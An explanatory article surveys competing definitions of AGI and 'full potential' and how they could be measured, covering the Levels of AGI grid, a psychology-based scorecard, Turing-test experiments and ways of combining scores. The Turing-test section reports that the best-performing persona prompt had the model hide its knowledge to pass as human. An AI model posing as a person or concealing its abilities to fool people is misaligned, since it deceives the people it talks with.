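# What would count as AI reaching its full potential, and can it be measured?

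## What "full potential" could mean

"Full potential" has no settled technical meaning for artificial intelligence (AI). Most published definitions in this area instead describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad ability at or above the human level. Sources disagree about which abilities count, which humans set the level and how to measure it. Reaching AGI would not necessarily mean reaching full potential, because a system might match people at every mental task and still fall far short of what machines could do. One type of AI could also reach its own limits without ever matching people. Whether AI has reached its full potential therefore depends on which condition the speaker means, and on whose or what potential.

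### Four readings

The most familiar view is that AI reaches its full potential when it equals human beings. Whether a system meets that standard depends on which humans it is compared with: typical adults, skilled workers, the best experts in each field, or humanity as a whole. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses well-educated adults. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced the "Levels of AGI" in a Google DeepMind paper, use adults who have the relevant skill and rank systems by percentile within that group. They don't require physical tasks. In their view, a robot body would make a system more general, but a system can be an AGI without one.

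Another reading is that AI reaches its full potential once it can do every job that people do. Surveys of AI researchers use two such targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could completely take over every occupation. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, which is outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". These definitions bring physical labour back in, since roofers and nurses do paid work, but they tend to leave out abilities without a price. Morris and colleagues criticize economic definitions for this, citing artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they grant that the market for books and films may partly capture such abilities.

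Someone who takes the word "full" literally may mean the highest ability that any machine could have. That lies beyond human equality, and perhaps beyond superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans, or all of humanity, across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, argued that human equality would be a poor stopping place. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would work without tiring, could be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling, and would pass signals a million times faster than neurons do. The highest possible ability is harder to define than a human level, though. *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, points out that every real system will solve some kinds of problems better than others. If so, "the highest ability" means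 little until someone says how to weigh one kind of problem against another.

On the remaining reading, AI reaches its full potential when people are making full use of its abilities. The closest published concept is transformative AI, defined by its effect, usually an economic change comparable to the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies build it into widely used products, and it begins to change productivity, labour markets or security on a large scale. The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT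 had 100 million users within two months of its launch), so the report warns against assuming the same lag for AI.

Morris and colleagues want to keep use out of the definition of AGI, because law, ethics and public acceptance would otherwise decide whether a machine qualifies. This is a reasonable objection to defining full potential by use. If a country banned AI from its hospitals, AI would move further from its potential even though the systems had lost none of their ability. The case for counting use is that Sarma and colleagues doubt controlled evaluations can firmly establish broad, real-world capability, and use in practice provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. But that is evidence of adoption (what people use a system to do) rather than capability (what it could do if people used it), and the difference matters for any claim that AI has reached its full potential.

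### How the term AGI spread

The term AGI has shifted between these readings since its first known use, in Gubrud's 1997 paper. Gubrud was writing about future wars, and he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. He wanted the term to cover systems that could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, whether or not they were conscious. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, but gives no example of its use from that time.

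Gubrud's coinage did not contribute to the term's later popularity. Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book came out in 2005. Its editors had rejected "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea, partly because it implied that everybody else's systems were weak and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about machines having minds.

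For these early users, the term described a research programme. Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects like the chess computer Deep Blue, which had shifted the field's focus to single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone who studied narrower problems.

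The meaning of AGI then shifted. Machines still struggled to handle objects, and Mitchell says common definitions stopped involving the physical world, until AGI meant whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or are really asking about consciousness. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig had declared that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They considered generality enough and treated the level of performance as a separate matter.

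Part of the trouble predates the term and comes from the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologists wrote mostly about learning, judgement and adaptation, and the AI researchers about reaching goals. One psychologist, E. G. Boring, equated intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Across the definitions, three features recurred: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

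They did not call their definition the correct one, and doubted that any definition could be objectively correct, but they preferred some for being more concise, precise and general. They also developed their definition into a formal measure, universal intelligence. The definition allows one agent to be more intelligent than another, but it doesn't specify how much intelligence would count as human or complete.

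### A test in place of a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dealt with the same difficulty by declining to define "think". He wrote that if the word's meaning lay in common usage, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the place of one player, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Some modern language models have passed versions of this test.

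This is an operational definition, or close to one, because it states which procedure and result would show that the thing is present. Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game because it is so unlike a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play well. Success in the game would therefore be stronger evidence about whether a machine thinks than failure would.

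Most attempts to measure AI ability now rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A threshold is a stated value on a measure that a system must reach to count as having met the goal, like the pass mark in an exam. A benchmark is saturated once the top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release. A full score on a fixed test means that the test has no questions hard enough to measure further progress, so the system's ability may still have a long way to go.

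Some measures have no maximum. One is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Tasks can always be longer, although evaluators may run short of long ones. Anyone who uses such a measure to define full potential therefore has to choose a threshold.

### The potential of what?

Turing expected readers to ask why nobody simply tried the experiment, since digital computers already existed. He answered that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. The distinction makes a large difference for the computer at Manchester, which he used as his example.

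"Full potential" could mean what a particular system does as it stands. In that sense, the potential of the Manchester machine, with the programmes people had written for it by 1950, was easy to judge, since nobody would have expected it to fool an interrogator. The potential of a single trained model today is harder to judge because its results depend on its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. Nobody can try every harness, so a test score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot.

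If the machine's hardware is fixed but it can run any programme, the limit comes from computing power. The Manchester machine could store about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing's forecast for the game assumed a store of about a billion, some six thousand times as much. Computing power limits systems of the 2020s in the same way. Science News reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on a test of abstract reasoning in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, so a claim about what o3 could do on such puzzles is incomplete without the budget.

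Turing also let the hardware vary. He asked whether one particular digital computer could play the game if it had enough storage and speed and a suitable programme. The choice of computer hardly matters, because he had shown that a digital computer with enough storage can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, given the right programme and leaving speed aside. For digital computers, then, the potential of one design is the same as the potential of all of them.

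That argument does not apply to what researchers now call a design, such as the large language model, which is one way of producing a programme. Any limits it has would not affect other programmes on the same hardware. Agüera y Arcas argues that mastery of language makes an open-ended set of tasks possible. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn better from far less reading than a human does. The two positions are compatible if today's design can handle a wide range of tasks but is still far from the best one.

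The broadest version of the question covers every AI programme that anyone could ever write. One system that performs a task is enough to show that machines can do it, but if every existing system fails, a future one might still succeed. If full potential means the highest possible ability, even a success doesn't show that AI has reached it, because a better machine might always follow. Only an argument about the limits of all possible machines could show that.

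### From a concept to a date

To say that AI reached some point in a given month, one needs a concept, a measure of it, a cut-off on the measure, and the time when a system passed the cut-off. Turing's forecast had all four. The concept was thinking, and the measure was how often an average interrogator would make the right identification after five minutes of questions. The cut-off was 70 per cent or less, and the time was "about fifty years" away, or around 2000. Any one of the four can be wrong even if the others are right.

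A concept fails when its name covers two different conditions, as HLMI does. Surveys have used the term for machines that outperform humans at every task, but Sarma and colleagues also record an older definition, from Müller and Bostrom, of machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Forecast dates from the two kinds of survey aren't comparable because respondents were answering different questions.

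A measure fails when it lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Law graduates sit a bar exam because passing is some evidence of how they will do the job. Mitchell warns that a machine with a similar score may be unable to do what the person could, and Science News reported in 2025 that generative models still routinely fabricated information when asked for legal briefs. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as a capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that researchers choose.

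Cut-offs fail because they are vague. Morris and colleagues call a system a "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system that does so on 60 tasks out of 100 and is hopeless at the other 40 passes if "most" means more than half, but fails if it means nine in ten. The paper specifies neither the tasks nor how many there are, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades AGI definitions on whether anyone could carry them out as tests, gives the framework only partial credit. Current systems do have uneven abilities, which some sources call "jagged", with very strong performance in some areas and weak performance in others. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 received an overall score of 57 per cent, with good results on knowledge and severe deficits in long-term memory. An average hides such a gap, whereas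 a rule requiring a minimum score in every domain would make the result depend on it.

The date AI reaches a milestone can be uncertain even when everything else is clear, because a capability will probably exist first inside the company that built it. A developer might finish training a model in March, see it pass the agreed test in May, release it in August and wait until October for outsiders to confirm the result, and there is a case for each of those dates. Forecasting platforms deal with this by publishing resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle a question or a bet. But Sarma and colleagues note that criteria concrete enough to check describe a narrower target than most people's idea of AGI, and that narrower targets are easier to reach, so the platforms' forecast dates are probably too early for the broader idea.

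## Matching human beings

One argument for using human beings as the standard is that they are the only known example of general intelligence. One person can hold a conversation, plan a journey, learn a newly invented card game and pick up an unfamiliar job over several months. A machine with the same range would have reached a level that is known to exist, whereas nobody can be sure in advance that a theoretical maximum exists. Human results also provide a pass mark for tests. A score of 64 on a new set of puzzles is hard to interpret without knowing whether ordinary adults get 60 or 95.

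Comparing AI with humans also requires no theory of intelligence. Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Human parity fits that advice, since a machine could equal a person at translation without translating the way a person does. The comparison is easier to understand than a score for abstract reasoning, which few people can interpret, because anyone can roughly picture a machine that does whatever their colleagues do at a keyboard. Turning that picture into a measurement is difficult.

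### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly limited set, such as playing chess, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They placed example systems on a grid of the two axes as of September 2023 and described the placements as approximate.

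| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none yet |
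| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet |

For English writing, for example, "skilled adults" means people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system may do much better on some tasks than its overall level suggests. In 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. Those ratings are now three years old. A later revision of the paper kept them but renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso".

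The grid can be used to compare other people's definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, were describing Emerging AGI. Shane Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, corresponds to Competent AGI. OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", corresponds to Exceptional AGI. Two people can agree about every ability a system has and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they apply the term to different levels.

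The comparison group changes, however, from an unskilled person at Level 1 to skilled adults at Level 2. The step between these levels is small for something nearly every adult can do, such as following a short story, because the two groups are almost the same, but it is enormous for proving theorems, where most people have no skill. A system's rating can also depend on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but suggest that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work.

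Besides giving no list of tasks and leaving "most" vague, the paper doesn't settle whether some tasks should be compulsory or whether the humans in the comparison may use tools. The most likely compulsory tasks are what it calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help and working out what other people are thinking. The paper suggests that the share of tasks a system must match people on is very high but probably below 100 per cent. It offers no benchmark of its own and recommends a "living" one, to which testers keep adding tasks. Showing that a system falls short of a level would be easier than showing that it has reached it, because one task that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule the level out.

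### Typical people or the whole human range

Legg, one of the paper's authors, divides human parity into two stages. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a system meeting a lower bar could still fail at things we expect anyone to do, while a much higher bar would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent.

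Full AGI comes when AI can achieve everything possible for human minds, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg separates the stages because building a machine that matches typical people doesn't prove that anyone knows how to build one that matches Einstein. He places superintelligence beyond full AGI, but he has tried several definitions of it and found a serious problem with each.

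He also describes a test for minimal AGI. Evaluators would collect thousands of tasks for which they know how people typically perform, and a system that failed any of them would not meet the definition. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two, perhaps longer, searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team could use any method, including looking inside the system. If the team found nothing, Legg would accept that for practical purposes minimal AGI had arrived. This partly answers the question of which tasks to include, because the initial list doesn't have to be complete if a team then searches for what it missed.

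The rule against any failure is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a battery has 100 tasks, nine adults in ten can pass each one, and passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. The chance that an adult passes all 100 is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. Abilities tend to go together, so the true chance would be higher, but many ordinary people would still fail a test of typical ability. Legg's standard requires being typical at everything, and few people are. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting "broad but imperfect generality", on the ground that individual people are inconsistent too.

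In the interview, recorded for release in December 2025, Legg thought that AI systems still fell short in learning new skills over a long period and in visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at one point in a diagram. He gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, a forecast he had published on his blog in 2009, and expected full AGI three to six years later. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. By late November he had raised the 50 per cent to 65, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The magazine gave the new figure for "AGI", without specifying minimal AGI as Legg's earlier forecast had.

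Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, demands more. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that AGI means a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all", in remarks that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. The system would have to be able to propose a breakthrough mathematical conjecture rather than only solve one, devise a new theory of physics as Einstein did with general relativity, or invent a new kind of art as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, citing elite athletes. He argues that human brains have done all of this, so a machine that cannot do it has not yet matched them.

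No individual meets this standard. Einstein, for example, did not invent a genre of painting. Hassabis is comparing AI with humanity as a whole, which makes sense if the question is what the human brain can do. That question is closer to the idea of potential than asking what the average person does. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts the definition and concludes that AGI will not come this decade. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg and Hassabis direct with James Manyika of Google, also defines AGI as a system showing all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one.

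Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for original science, which would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). The test has a definite result, and a system couldn't pass by remembering the answer if its builders kept all later physics out of the training data. But the test covers only one of the abilities he asks for, and a failure would be hard to interpret because the system might have had too little data to learn from.

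Work published in November 2026 makes it more pressing to distinguish solving problems from posing them. Inc. Russia reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prepare a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The original version had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of successful technical checks by 27 November, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a proof, had not yet recognized one.

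If the proof holds, it is an extraordinary achievement of the type that Hassabis ranks second, because a person posed the problem. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity that comes closer to the type he ranks first. Physicists are still debating the approach, and Chandrasekaran shares the credit with the model.

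Hassabis's forecast has changed along with the results. At Davos he predicted AGI in five to ten years, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Free Press Journal described his October definition in terms of cognition alone, without the comparison to athletes. If he has dropped the physical requirement, the change in his date may partly reflect an easier target.

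### The imitation game

Turing's game compares machines with people at only one activity. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original version, in which the hidden players are a woman and a man who pretends to be her. A machine takes the man's place and is judged by whether it fools the interrogator as often as a man would. Researchers now usually have a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

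Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled experiment of this type with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the website Prolific. They registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned roles at random. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The experiment tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with a minimal prompt and with a detailed persona, and used GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as baselines. The results below show how often interrogators chose the AI as the human across 1,023 games.

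| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would have chosen the AI as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 with a persona was chosen significantly more often than that in both groups, so people found it more convincing than the humans it played against. LLaMa's rate with a persona was not significantly different from 50 per cent among the undergraduates, which also counts as a pass if passing means interrogators can't tell the difference. Without personas, both models were chosen significantly less than half the time among the undergraduates.

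Turing's forecast would be easier to satisfy, because it allowed interrogators to be right in up to 70 per cent of games. They were right in 64 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent against LLaMa when the models had no persona. *Who are you?* treats the 70 per cent figure as a separate prediction, not as the game's pass mark.

One objection is that if interrogators can simply guess, a machine's success might show only that they were careless. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators identified the human in 77 per cent of its games, so the experiment could detect a weak machine. But ELIZA won the rest, and Morris and colleagues had complained before the experiment that the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. Jones and Bergen found that many interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic and didn't match their idea of an AI. These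 interrogators had reasons for their choice, but the reasons had little to do with intelligence.

The persona raises a different problem. The prompt had the model play an introverted 19-year-old interested in internet culture, reply mostly in under five words and avoid showing extensive knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen think it makes no difference whether the credit belongs to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt, since developers could train a model to behave that way without being told. This seems right about credit, but the winning strategy was still to appear to know less. Lack of knowledge was among the most reliable signs that a player really was human, so a model that is better than people at most subjects has to hide that to pass as human.

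Interrogators rarely looked for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or used a trick that often makes language models abandon their instructions. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain the models' wins, because to win, a model had to seem more human than a real person. The ELIZA games weaken that argument, since a machine can also win when the interrogator has a mistaken idea of how machines behave. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the game measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. They suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might make the models win less often.

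A game's pass mark also depends on how often real people pass. *Who are you?* reports that in an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games, while real people passed in 66 per cent. GPT-4 therefore fell short of the human rate even though it passed about half the time.

### Which humans?

Whether a system counts as matching human beings can depend on which people it is compared with. In an invented example, a system scores 55 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test. If the typical adult scores 50, the system has matched typical people, and the result counts towards Legg's minimal AGI. Working bookkeepers have a median score of 80, and only one in twenty scores below 55. That puts the system at their 5th percentile, far below the 50th that Morris and colleagues require for their Competent level. The best bookkeepers score 98, so the system is 43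 points short under a definition that requires the highest human ability.

The well-educated adults in *A Definition of AGI* would probably score between typical adults and bookkeepers, while definitions that concern paid work require a comparison with bookkeepers themselves. Test conditions matter as much as the choice of group. If typical adults could use a spreadsheet, their score might rise from 50 to 70, and the system would no longer match even them.

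Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from this kind of variation that "human-level intelligence" doesn't name a fixed property. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up their abilities. He also argues that choosing a representative human wouldn't be enough, because human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. People therefore handle everyday language easily but fail at large-scale arithmetic. He considers "human-level" a sociological comparison that can't serve as a theoretical definition.

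His alternative makes the missing choices explicit. He measures the generality of a system *A* as its average performance over a stated mixture of tasks:

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\,[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Here τ is a task, μ gives the probability of drawing each task, Π is the system's score on the task, and *B* is its budget of resources such as computing power, time and tools. Changing μ can change which of two systems is more general. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on language tasks and 0.3 on visual ones, while a person scores 0.7 on both. If 80 per cent of the tasks drawn are language tasks, the machine averages 0.78 and beats the person. If the two kinds are equally likely, it averages 0.60 and loses. Both results are correct, and the scores alone give no way to choose between them.

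"Human-level" becomes definite once someone specifies the comparison group, tasks, scoring and conditions. For example, evaluators could test whether a system is "at least as accurate as the median licensed bookkeeper on these 500 tasks, with the same software and time limit." This is consistent with Majumdar's position that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, without such details. A claim of parity with humans also doesn't require humans to be general in his formal sense. Legg's minimal AGI requires only that a machine can do what people typically do, whatever limits human minds have.

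Comparing AI with a specific group solves the problem, but it gives up the broad claim that made human parity attractive. Matching the median bookkeeper doesn't show that a system matches human beings in general, and the choice of group still has to be justified. The right group depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer deciding whether to buy a system should compare it with the people who would otherwise do the work. A historian who wants to mark when machines became general thinkers, as people are, has good reason to use typical adults, as Legg does.

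Typical adults are far too low a standard for AI's full potential, because exceptional people already show that more is possible. The most defensible human standard is the whole range of human achievement. Legg uses that standard to define full AGI, but he says that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit.

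## Scoring well on tests of thinking and learning

Psychologists use a list of abilities to compare people with one another, and *A Definition of AGI* adapts it into a scorecard for machines. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the list, and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they set the pass mark at 100 per cent.

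The AI researcher François Chollet also wants to measure progress with tests, but he thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, and a system with enough practice can score well on a skill without learning efficiently. Similar models can get very different results under the two approaches.

### A scorecard for the mind

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model of how human mental abilities fit together. Researchers built it with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at another, researchers treat both as signs of one underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the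 bottom. Nearly all the main intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it, at least implicitly.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the machine scorecard with McGrew's version, which has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out abilities that depend on the body, such as smell, touch and movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. They grouped the rest into ten abilities worth ten points each.

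| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
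| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system earns points on specific tasks. It can earn the two points for science by getting the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the American Advanced Placement exams for school students. For common sense, it gets full marks or none, and must score more than 85 per cent on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and more than 80 per cent on one about moral judgements. Some tasks need a human tester. In one, the tester plays a piece of video-game music and asks whether most people in the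 country would have heard it.

The definition consists of tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace a set when a better one appears and reword questions to catch a model that has seen the answers. This also makes the result depend partly on the tester's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals, so GPT-5's total of 57 is one team's estimate.

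Full marks are also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They require competition-level geometry, undergraduate probability, and top grades on exams where often only about a fifth of students earn one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100 per cent as mastery of every tested area, and many graduates would probably lose points on calculus or rhythm. A machine could therefore do better than most educated adults overall and still fall short of AGI by this definition.

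### What the uneven profile means

GPT-5 gets full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but none for storing new memories. Its internal settings don't change after training, so on its own it starts each session with no memory of the last, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

A large vocabulary is evidence that a person's long-term memory works, because the person had to learn the words and keep them. GPT-5 acquired its vocabulary during training, before anybody used it, so its vocabulary is not evidence of whether it will remember what a user told it yesterday. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on patterns in human scores, and some of those patterns may not hold for machines, which is a reason to test each ability separately, as the scorecard does.

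Users can partly hide a model's weakness by relying on one of its strengths, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time someone asks it a question. This works for a large document or a collection of code, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up information over weeks. Similarly, letting a model search the web makes it invent fewer facts but doesn't improve its own recall.

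A weakness in one ability can also lower the score for another. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott suspect that poor vision causes most of the models' remaining trouble with reasoning. If so, the scorecard counts the same weakness twice, and GPT-5 reasons better than its score of 7 out of 10 suggests.

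They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but they think memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. The project's website was little help in checking progress towards that score, because in August 2026 the newest model listed there was still GPT-5, which was a year old.

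### How to combine ten scores

Adding up the points gives the average score across the ten abilities, but there are other ways to combine the scores. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its average is 90, but its minimum is 0, and so is its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. With a pass mark of 85, the system would count as an AGI by its average but not by the other two measures.

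| Rule | Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | Nine at 100, one at 1 | All ten at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 90.1 | 85 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 63 | 85 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 85 |

The system with the missing ability has a higher average than the one that is good at everything, but a lower geometric mean and a lower minimum. Which measure is right depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for the lack of another. It can for a system that answers physics questions, where memory of last week hardly matters, but not for a personal assistant, which has to remember instructions from one day to the next.

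The stricter rules also have faults. The geometric mean rises from 0 to 63 when the weakest ability goes from 0 to 1 per cent, a change that no user would notice. The geometric mean and the minimum are both 0 for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so neither reflects the large improvement between the two models. If GPT-5 had scored one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 49 and its average 58.

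All three rules belong to one family, the power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the *x* values are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. Setting *p* to 1 gives the average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) plots models' scores across a range of exponents and uses the area under each curve, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of *p*, though researchers still have to choose the range.

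The official pass mark of 100 per cent avoids this disagreement, because a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 on every ability. Any lower mark brings the problem back. Khoja's figure of 95 is fairly safe, because a system can average more than 95 only if it scores above 50 per cent on every ability. A pass mark of 90 would allow one ability to be missing entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about exactly this case and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

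Weights matter as well. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the list divides up the mind. McGrew's list has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two. If they had kept it as one ability and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 instead of 57 with the same answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory, uses five areas and gives half the weight to physical and sensory ability, so a system with a perfect mind and no body would score 50 per cent on its measure of generality.

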